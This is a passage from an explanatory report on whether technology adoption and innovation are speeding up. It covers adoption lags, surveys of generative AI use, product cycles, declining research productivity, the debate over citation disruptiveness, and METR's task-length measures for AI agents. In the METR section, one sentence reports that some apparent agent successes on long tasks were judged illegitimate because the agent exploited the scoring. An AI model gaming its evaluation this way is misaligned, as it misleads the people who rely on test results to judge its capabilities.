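| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 years |
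| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 32 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 years |
| 2G | 1991 | 23 | 8 years |
| 3G | 2001 | 43 | 7 years |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 years |

Fink and colleagues regress the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention and find that the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year. Over a century, the typical lag falls by two thirds, from about 78 years for a technology invented in 1820 to about 26 years for one invented in 1920.

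Adoption lags have shrunk more slowly in advanced economies, by 0.68% a year against 1.22% in developing ones. At 0.68%, the lag takes about a century to halve. Much of the worldwide acceleration therefore consists of poorer countries adopting sooner what richer countries already had. A regulator in Washington or Berlin would have seen less acceleration than the world average suggests.

The fitted lines for rich and poor countries are unreliable if extended very far, because they cross at an invention date of about 1980. For later inventions, the equation predicts that poor countries would get new technology before rich ones.

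### How much of the decline is real?

The most dramatic evidence of faster adoption comes from mobile networks. Fink and colleagues report that adoption lags fall by 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990, about six times the earlier rate. But 2G, 3G and 4G are the only post-1990 technologies in the data, so the trend rests on just three invention dates. All three were also upgrades. An operator launching 4G already had masts, licences, shops and paying customers, whereas the builders of a country's first railway had to lay track. The data also count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. For advanced economies, the post-1990 trend is based on 12 estimates, and Fink and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it.

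(The abstract adds some confusion by giving a lag of 15 years for post-2000 technologies. The only two in the sample are 3G and 4G, with mean lags of 7 and 2.)

The paper reports a separate regression for earlier inventions, which leaves out the three networks. In that regression, the lag shrinks by 0.92% a year worldwide and 0.57% a year in advanced economies. The long-run trend therefore holds without the networks, though at that rate the lag in advanced economies takes about 120 years to halve.

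These regressions exclude many of the estimates. Fink and colleagues discard any that place adoption more than ten years before invention, and any that are not statistically significant. Only 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs remain. For PCs, 63 of 64 remain, but for 2G only 23 of 110 do, and for the three mobile generations together the share is 39%. Comin and Mestieri explain that most of their implausible estimates come from series that miss the early, curved part of the diffusion curve, which is needed to estimate the lag reliably.

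Some of the estimates that pass the significance test are still odd. In at least a tenth of the countries with a usable 4G estimate, the estimated arrival date is earlier than 4G's commercial launch in Norway in 2009. But the test probably didn't create the downward trend. A lag of 50 years passes with a standard error of 25 years, while a lag of two years needs a standard error of about one. It is therefore harder for short lags to pass, so if anything the test makes the decline look smaller than it was.

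Solar power and electric cars fit poorly with the claim that everything now spreads quickly. The fitted line predicts a lag of about 17 years for a technology invented in 1954, but solar took 56. For a technology invented in 1973, it predicts 14 years, which is exactly right for PCs and mobile phones, but electric cars took 37. In the paper's analysis of what drives the lags, differences between technologies explain 58% of the variation on their own, and differences between countries explain 28%.

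The electric car also shows how much the measured adoption lag depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype for an urban electric car. By that measure, electric cars took nearly four decades to reach the 21 countries studied, and they reached all of them at almost the same time, around 2010. The estimated lags have a standard deviation of only one year. Almost all of the delay was therefore a wait for a car worth buying, and very little was due to the technology spreading slowly between countries. Electric cars had also been on sale around 1900, and counting from then would give a lag of over a century.

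The paper counts from commercial launch for the mobile generations, after engineers had finished most of their work, but from a cell at Bell Labs for solar. Some of the difference between 2 years and 56 therefore comes from defining invention in two different ways.

The table also leaves out unfinished cases, which makes recent technologies look fast. Because the data end in 2023, no recorded 4G lag can exceed 14 years. Suppose a third of technologies had always taken 10 years to spread, a third 30 years and a third 50 years. In 2023, a researcher would find an average lag of 30 years for technologies invented in 1900, 20 years for those from 1985 and 10 years for those from 2005, even though technologies were not spreading any faster.

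In Comin and Mestieri's 2017 list, every technology invented since 1950 had a mean adoption lag of between 6 and 19 years. The list left out solar cells, electric cars and modern wind turbines, although all three had existed for decades. Adding them introduced lags of 56, 37 and 23 years for the same period.

Measurement problems also make the adoption of some older technologies look slower than it was. About half of the 86 countries with a usable tractor estimate have a lag of 69 years, which puts the tractor's arrival in 1961. About half of the fertiliser estimates also give 1961, 51 years after 1910. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's international farm statistics begin in 1961, so these dates probably mark the start of the data, not the arrival of the technology. The true lags must be shorter, and correcting them would flatten the trend somewhat.

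Even so, adoption delays fell between the early nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. Technologies from that period have had ample time to spread, and the drop from 117 years for spindles to 14 for the oxygen steel furnace of 1950 is too large for starting dates to explain. The evidence is much weaker for the more common claim that adoption has sped up again in the past few decades.

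### Years to 50 million users

Popular charts do not account for these difficulties. The best-known kind shows how long the telephone, radio, television and various apps took to reach 50 million users, with the times falling from decades to days.

Charts of how long technologies took to reach 50 million users set a threshold that was harder to reach in the past. Fifty million people made up about 3% of the world's population in 1900 and make up about 0.6% now. In 1880, when the telephone was four years old, the whole United States had about 50 million people. The charts also compare technologies that demand very different amounts of expense and effort from users. A telephone subscriber needed a wire to the house, while an app's user installs it on a phone bought for other reasons. The charts also leave out apps that nobody wanted.

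Charts that use percentages avoid the population problem but not the others. CCIA's *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from a technology trade association, plots generative AI on the same axes as smartphones, the internet, cars and electrification. Electricity took about three decades to reach 10% of US households. But the electricity line shows the share of homes connected to a grid, which had to be wired first, while the AI line shows the share of adults who have used a tool.

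Even for one technology in one country, sources differ on how long adoption took. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) counts from the IBM PC in August 1981 and finds that the PC took about 12 years to approach 40% of American adults. The same rise took 20 years if counted from 1973, WIPO's invention date. An anonymous web page, *Adopted faster than any technology in history*, gives 17 years. For the internet, the St. Louis Fed counts about five years from April 1995, when the network opened to commercial traffic. Counting from WIPO's date of 1983 gives 17 years, and WIPO estimates that the internet had reached the average country in the sample by 1989, six years before the St. Louis Fed's start date.

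According to the same web page, ChatGPT reached more than 54% of US adults in 33 months, but the survey behind that number covers all generative AI tools.

### How heavily countries use what they adopt

Early arrival matters less if a country then makes little use of the technology, which was the pattern outside the West for most of the past two centuries. Comin and Mestieri found that as the gap in arrival dates between Western and non-Western countries narrowed, the gap in intensity of use widened. For each year later that a technology was invented, its intensity of use in non-Western countries fell by 0.50% relative to Western countries. On their fitted line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at 55% of the Western level, and one invented in 1920 at 33%.

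Differences in when countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them help explain why incomes diverged. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, the income gap grew 2.9-fold, about three quarters of the actual increase. Later adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

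Fink and colleagues report that the gap has begun to close. They find that relative intensity in developing economies still falls by 0.29% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, but rises by 1.2% for those invented afterward. They estimate that 4G use in developing economies is 135% of the level in advanced ones, which they describe as leapfrogging.

But the later technologies are again the three mobile networks, for which the data record coverage rather than use. Coverage can't exceed 100% of a population and is already close to that in rich countries, so the 135% figure can't mean that 4G reaches a larger share of people in poor countries. The figure is probably high because the model measures each technology relative to national income, and poor countries have more people per dollar of income. The data are better for the internet itself, where average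 intensity across the sample is 44% of the level in advanced economies.

Their headline figure for all technologies, which puts developing economies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, also needs correcting because the average includes the advanced economies. Their regression for developing economies alone gives 44%.

### How far generative AI has spread

Generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) arrived in other countries with almost no lag. Fink and colleagues note that the United States' share of traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% a month later. Anyone with a browser and an internet connection could use it, unless a government or the provider blocked access.

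Depth of adoption is harder to establish, and survey results vary widely because the surveys measure different things. Most of the table's figures for individuals come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They appear in Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

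| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 54.6% | 2025 |
| Workers who use it for their job at all | 40.7% | November 2025 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job every day in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |
| Working hours in which people used it | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
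| Working hours saved, by users' own estimate | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 25, and both are valid measures of how far AI has spread. A 2.2% share of a 40-hour week is 53 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users.

Generative AI use at work is still growing, mostly because more workers are using it. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers using it in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of all work hours assisted by it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that weekly users used AI for about 15% of their working hours at the start and 16% at the end. New users account for roughly three quarters of the growth in assisted hours.

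Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) examined the same question by task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those involved AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%, and no task does. They call this "widespread but shallow". People with nearly identical jobs differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

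They also found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose work includes tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning the tool takes effort once, after which new uses take little more. If so, use will deepen as people gain experience, though the hours data show only a little of that so far.

Workers' reports of time saved are consistent with this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many extra hours recent AI users said they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, 31% said one to two, and 15% said more than four. Another 10% reported saving no time, and 3% reported losing time.

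Figures for firms vary even more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* reports that by August, Census figures ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. Yet American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that a survey of executives, taken at almost the same time as the earlier Census figures, put the share at 78% in the United States and 69% across four countries.

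Part of the difference comes from weighting. In a hypothetical group of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI, while the tenth has 910 employees, 20 of whom use AI in the marketing department. Adoption is 10% by number of firms and 91% when weighted by employment, but only 2% of workers use AI. The executive survey weights by employment. In the real economy, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs.

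Allen considers differences in samples and units the main reason for the gap between 18% and 78%. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census data by employment, which raised the figure from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must come from who answers, which firms take part and how the question is worded.

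The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured adoption rate. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the question to cover use in any business function, the measured rate rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes. Combining the two series therefore shows a surge that never took place. Adoption did grow under the old wording, however. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, gives 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 and 10% by September 2025, so the share of firms using AI roughly doubled in under two years.

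Few of these firms have reorganised their work. Among the adopters that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57% use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help with tasks that people still do. Of those that have used it to replace tasks, 71% have replaced a small number, and only 2% of firms report cutting jobs. The Census survey had a response rate of about 10%, so its figures could be too high or too low, but executives give a similar account. In the four-country survey, nearly nine in ten said that AI had had little measurable effect on productivity or employment (Tsipursky, 2026, *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected*).

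Change appears to be faster in some areas. In the New York Fed's regional survey, AI use among service firms rose from 40% in 2025 to over 60% in 2026, although usually only a small share of each firm's workers used it (quoted in Human Progress, *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*). In Gallup's polling, 27% of employees at companies that use AI reported significant disruption at work over the past year, compared with 12% at other companies (reported in Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*), but companies that adopt AI may have been changing faster anyway.

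### Against the PC and the internet at the same age

The fairest comparison uses similar surveys, one country and the same kind of starting date. The St. Louis Fed counts from each technology's first mass-market product, which for generative AI is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. By August 2024, 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the PC 20% after three. Generative AI reached 54.6% in less than three years, still ahead of both earlier technologies at the same stage.

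Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) conclude that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the PC or the internet when use at home is included, but that adoption at work has been only about as fast as it was for the PC.

A PC in 1984 also required more of an employer, who had to buy the machine, find a desk for it and train somebody to use it. An office with PCs had therefore already made some changes. Using a chatbot once in the past week requires none of this, and it relies on computers and connections already in place, much as 4G relied on existing masts. Yet generative AI has spread at work only as fast as the PC did, which suggests that deciding what to do with a tool takes longer than obtaining it.

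Institutions therefore face different rates of adoption of the same technology, depending on which uses they oversee. A consumer agency concerned with what chatbots tell the public had less than two years before a third of American adults were using them outside work. For a labour ministry, which is concerned with their use at work, adoption has so far been closer to the pace at which office computers spread.

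## Are inventions and products replaced at shorter intervals?

Adoption data measure how a technology spreads, but not how soon another replaces it. Researchers have used sales records, research budgets, patents and lists of great inventions to test whether the intervals between product generations and between major innovations are shrinking.

### Product generations and rival firms

The conventional view is that product life cycles are getting shorter. Barry Bayus, a marketing scientist at the University of North Carolina, tested this on desktop computers, an industry where shorter cycles would be most expected. His data covered about 600 manufacturers and 2,800 models between 1974 and 1992.

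Bayus's study of personal computers found no acceleration in product replacement, according to *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary by INFORMS, the professional society that published the study. Sales of 8-bit computers took 11 years to peak, and sales of the 16-bit machines that followed took 14. Intel brought out a new microprocessor about every three years throughout. The 20 leading manufacturers were not systematically shortening how long their models stayed on sale.

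Market-wide statistics nevertheless make product lifetimes appear to have fallen. Bayus traced this to new firms, whose first products tended to use older technology and were sold for a shorter time. Suppose established firms keep each model on sale for five years and new firms for two. If new firms' share of models rises from 20% to 60%, the average lifetime falls from 4.4 years to 3.2, even though no firm has changed how long it sells its models.

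The evidence is fairly narrow. Only two generations of PC had reached their sales peak by 1992, so the comparison of 11 years with 14 rests on a single pair. Bayus expected the results to hold up to 1998, but the data can't show that, or what happened later with smartphones. For durable goods in general, Wieser (2017) describes some periods when owners replaced things faster and others when they replaced them more slowly.

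The time before competitors enter a new product's market, as distinct from the time before the product is replaced, has fallen sharply. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time from commercial introduction to the entry of later competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986, a rate of halving about every 23 years. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first. Growing markets also contributed.

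Unfinished cases may exaggerate the fall, as they do with adoption lags, and forty-six products over a century leave few for each period. But the drop is tenfold, so even if it is considerably overstated, there would still be a fall.

Bayus's result and Agarwal and Gort's are compatible because a rival's arrival doesn't end a product's life. Both firms may go on selling the same kind of machine for another ten years. Faster entry helps explain the impression, which Bayus rejected, that products are being replaced at shorter intervals. When rivals enter sooner, more of the models on the market come from newcomers, whose models had shorter lives.

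When new firms enter a market sooner, products may also come into wide use sooner. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, which covers American products from the past 150 years, argues that sales start low because the first versions are primitive, and take off after new firms have entered and quality has improved.

Earlier competition and shorter product generations pose different problems for a regulator. An agency overseeing a new product in 1900 could expect, on average, to deal with only the pioneering firm for three decades. By the 1970s, it could expect competitors after about three years, perhaps with different designs. But Bayus's figures give no reason to think that if an agency had written a rule for each generation of PC, the later rules would have gone out of date sooner than the earlier ones.

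### A steady pace at a rising cost

Intel's three-year rhythm could have become easier or harder to maintain over time, and sales data would look the same either way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study by four economists, found that progress of this kind became much harder to maintain. They start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

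Research productivity is the percentage improvement each researcher produces. Many models of economic growth assume it is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

Bloom and colleagues use Moore's law as their main test. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. They estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing total research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold by 2014.

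| | 1971 | 2014 | 2014, if research productivity had not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Growth rate of transistor count | 35% a year | 35% a year | 630% a year |
| Doubling time | 2 years | 2 years | about 40 days |

Since 18 times the effort produced the same growth rate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. The estimate depends on which spending is included. A narrow count of semiconductor research gives a factor of 8 and a broad one gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth from a small firm into a large one.

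The result also depends on treating an idea as a proportional improvement. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly two-million-fold increase. If output is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, output per researcher was more than 100,000 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. But the proportional measure is the relevant one for innovation cycles, because the cycle here is the time the transistor count takes to double. That time stayed at about two years only because the industry kept expanding its research.

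Farming shows much the same pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while the effective number of researchers improving the seeds rose 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009. But in the 2017 version of the study, research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3% a year when research on crop protection is also counted. The published version's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is therefore slightly too strong.

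Bloom and colleagues found that research has become less productive across the US economy as a whole, as well as within individual fields. Since the 1930s, effective research has risen 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) has slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. These figures include new fields, so moving from one field to the next, as from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors, doesn't seem to have offset the decline within each. The economy-wide figure is rougher than the one for chips because productivity growth has causes other than invention, but both show a decline. An essay about the study on the blog Nintil mentions a later follow-up that extends the result beyond the United States.

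If the chip industry had stopped adding researchers and research productivity had kept falling at 6.8% a year, the doubling time would have grown from two years to four in about a decade. The slowdown might have been milder, since Bloom and colleagues suspect that the rapid expansion of research was using up the easier ideas. These data show no sign of shortening cycles, but they do not cover AI systems that can do research, which would add a new source of research effort.

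### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents break with earlier work far less than they used to. Their data, as The Economist reported, covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether later work that cites a paper also cites the paper's own references:

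CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that within five years, six papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and twelve cite only the references. The score is then (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it made earlier proposals largely irrelevant.

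Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Scores for patents fell steeply too.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) points out that the index is misleading when a database lists no references for a paper. B and R are then zero, so the paper scores 1 if anyone cites it. In the example above, losing the reference list would raise the score from 0.2 to 1. If such records become less common over time, the average score can fall without any change in science. For example, if 30% of an early year's records lack references and the rest average 0.02, the overall average is 0.31. If only 5% lack them in a later year, the overall average is 0.07.

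A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1 from the original study's histograms, though they remained in its averages. Without them, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some.

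Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that many of the errors were in their critics' data. For much of their analysis of papers, Holst and colleagues had used SciSciNet, an open database with about three times as many records without references as the database in the original study. Park and colleagues traced the excess to editorials, obituaries, reviews and books, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues opened, 48 also appear in the original database, and 45 of those have their references recorded there.

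This weakens the critique but doesn't refute it, because the 970,000 hidden papers come from the original database. Removing them is also an imperfect test, since it excludes every paper with the top score, including any that were disruptive.

The two groups also disagree about a simulation that shuffles citations at random while preserving how many each paper makes and receives. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled network, which suggests that the decline could occur without any change in the content of science. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling effectively preserves R, so the two networks should show similar declines. When they leave R out of the index, they find a decline only in the real network.

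The most useful comparison comes from a regression the critics designed, which treats papers without recorded references separately. When Park and colleagues ran it on their original data, the score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this decline large because it is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the unadjusted averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so roughly a fifth of the decline remains. This is only a rough comparison because the regression has other controls too. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change in score can move a paper past many others.

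*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, and both sides declared the matter largely settled. Holst's university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, announced that almost the entire decline disappears, while Park's business school, INSEAD, announced that the decline is still there and large. The critique's title has more cautious wording than either announcement, with artefacts that "can partially drive" the measured decline.

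Longer reference lists are a separate problem because they push the score toward zero. The more references a paper has, the more later papers will cite at least one of them, which raises R. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) adjusted for such changes and found little more than noise in the trend from 1995 to 2015. In their review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues from Park's group object that the steepest fall came before 1995.

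For patents, the evidence of a large decline is weaker still. The original data begin in 1976, so a patent from 1980 appears without its references to older patents and looks more original than it was. University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive* describes how the economists Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored those references. The average score for 1980 patents then dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, compared with 0.04 for 2005 patents, so most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues still find a significant fall for patents using their critics' regression, but its separate term for patents with no recorded references doesn't correct for patents that are missing only some of theirs.

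Wu and colleagues catalogue 105 studies of whether disruption is declining, and most report that it is. Many of these studies apply versions of the same citation index to overlapping databases, so their results are not fully independent. Evidence that doesn't rely on citations is therefore more valuable. Some of this evidence, from company and census data on how often firms displace one another, also points to less disruption.

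Other studies that don't use citations may have a version of the 1976 problem. One study of 4,114 car models from 2014 to 2023 finds that the earlier models were more disruptive. But the 2014 models have no predecessors in the dataset, which may make them look more disruptive than they were.

### Dating the major innovations

Even if the fall in average disruptiveness were undisputed, disruptive work could still be arriving more often. If 2% of 10,000 patents a year are highly disruptive, there are 200 of them. If the share halves while the total rises to 50,000, there are 500, and they arrive closer together.

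Counts of highly disruptive work show a different trend from the averages. One study in Wu and colleagues' catalogue covers 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half to under a fifth, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. For patents, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive ones has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. An institution that has to react to disruptive inventions must deal with the same number of them even if many minor patents lower the average.

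Even a highly disruptive patent is a much smaller event than the arrival of electricity. People usually use lists of milestones to study events on that larger scale. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis have both used lists running from early life to the computer to argue that the gaps between major events have been shrinking over time.

Some of that shrinkage is surely real, since thousands of years separate farming from writing. But a list will show acceleration even if events arrive at a constant rate, provided that its compiler remembers recent ones in finer detail. Suppose the compiler includes about seven events from each tenfold stretch of the past. The gaps between them then look like this:

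| Years before the present | Events on the list | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 7 | 13 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 7 | 130 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 1,300 years |

On a chart with logarithmic scales, the gaps between listed events fall on a straight line that heads toward zero at the present day. Someone who compiled a list the same way in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking toward zero in 1900. Combining several people's lists, as Kurzweil did, doesn't remove the bias if they were all compiled around the same date. A better test would compare lists from different centuries, which should all converge on the same date if the acceleration is real.

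Dividing recent technologies more finely than older ones can also make innovation appear to accelerate over much shorter periods. The list that Fink and colleagues used to study adoption lags has separate entries for mobile phones, 2G, 3G and 4G, with invention dates 18, 10 and 8 years apart. It has only one entry for the fixed telephone, which went from manual switchboards to automatic exchanges. That was reasonable for measuring adoption, but the apparent acceleration in the invention dates comes largely from how finely the list divides its entries.

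Measures built from patent text avoid this kind of hindsight, because software can compare the wording of every patent, including forgotten ones. These measures don't show acceleration. Wu and colleagues report that a study by Bowen and colleagues put the average disruptive potential of US patents in 2010 at roughly a quarter of its peak. Another study, by Boot and Vladimirov, used both text and citations and found a substantial rise in the share of patents that are not disruptive. These results are again averages and shares, so they count against the idea that the typical invention is becoming more radical, but they don't show when the major inventions occurred.

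Only the time before competitors enter a new market has clearly shortened. Generations of desktop PC did not get shorter between 1974 and 1992. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years until at least 2014, though maintaining that pace required steeply increasing amounts of research. Highly disruptive papers seem to appear about as often as they did in the 1960s, and highly disruptive patents somewhat more often than in 1980. The theory of urban scaling requires the interval between major innovations to shrink, but nobody has a reliable measure of it. There have been too few major innovations since the Industrial Revolution to establish a trend, and the longer lists depend too heavily on what their compilers happened to remember.

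## Is AI shortening innovation cycles?

The records of chips, patents and papers mostly stop before AI systems could do research, so they leave out a possible new cause of acceleration. AI could shorten the time between model generations, the time its abilities take to double, and the time people need to finish research in any field. There is far more evidence about AI's own progress than about its effect on other sciences.

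### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a task an AI agent can finish. (An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simple notation, the curve is

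chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. With h at eight hours and b at 0.9, it has an 87% chance on a one-hour task and a 22% chance on a 32-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. They are also more predictable than a 50% success rate suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

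Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts the horizon at two seconds in 2019 and about 17 hours in April 2026. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196.5 days, and 7.1-fold if it doubles every 129 days.

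As with Moore's law, even steep growth is evidence of a shortening cycle only if the doubling time falls. Here it fell from 196.5 days to about 130, but part of that drop comes from a change in the test. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, 16% below the figure for the whole record, compared with 33% below with the newer set, which has more long tasks.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test contains too few tasks that the best models fail. It has published no horizon for most models released since April. Extrapolating the trend would put the horizon at around 60 hours by early December 2026. Small corrections also matter more for long horizons. METR cut its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 after finding a statistical mistake. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged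 at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. METR's *Notes* report that, on a different coding test, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee, even though two of them topped its index of AI capability. These results are good reasons not to read the horizon as the share of jobs that AI can do, a habit that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises. They cast less doubt on the trend, since METR found similar exponential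 growth in other fields, though at different levels.

### Has capability growth sped up?

Epoch AI's index combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before, with the pace rising 90% in April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI tested four measures and found acceleration in the index, METR's time horizons and a composite of mathematics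 tests, but not in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose in a straight line after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. This fits a single increase in pace followed by steady progress at the new rate, rather than a cycle that keeps getting shorter.

There may have been a second step since. Scores rose about 20 points in a year, from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 to 174 in November 2026. But this calculation depends heavily on one new model, and Epoch AI changed its statistical method in early November 2026. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores whenever it adds models, which can shift them by a few points.

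Revenue growth is another popular sign of acceleration, but changes in each company's share of the total can distort it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share would increase the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster than before. Bayus found the same effect in personal computers, where an influx of new firms made product lives appear to shrink.

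The cost of this progress has also risen steeply, as it did for chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. AI capability has thus partly followed the pattern Bloom and colleagues found elsewhere, where rapid progress requires ever more inputs.

### The months between models

The table lists some of the most capable models of the past two years. Epoch AI and the developers supply the dates.

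| Model | Developer | Release | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
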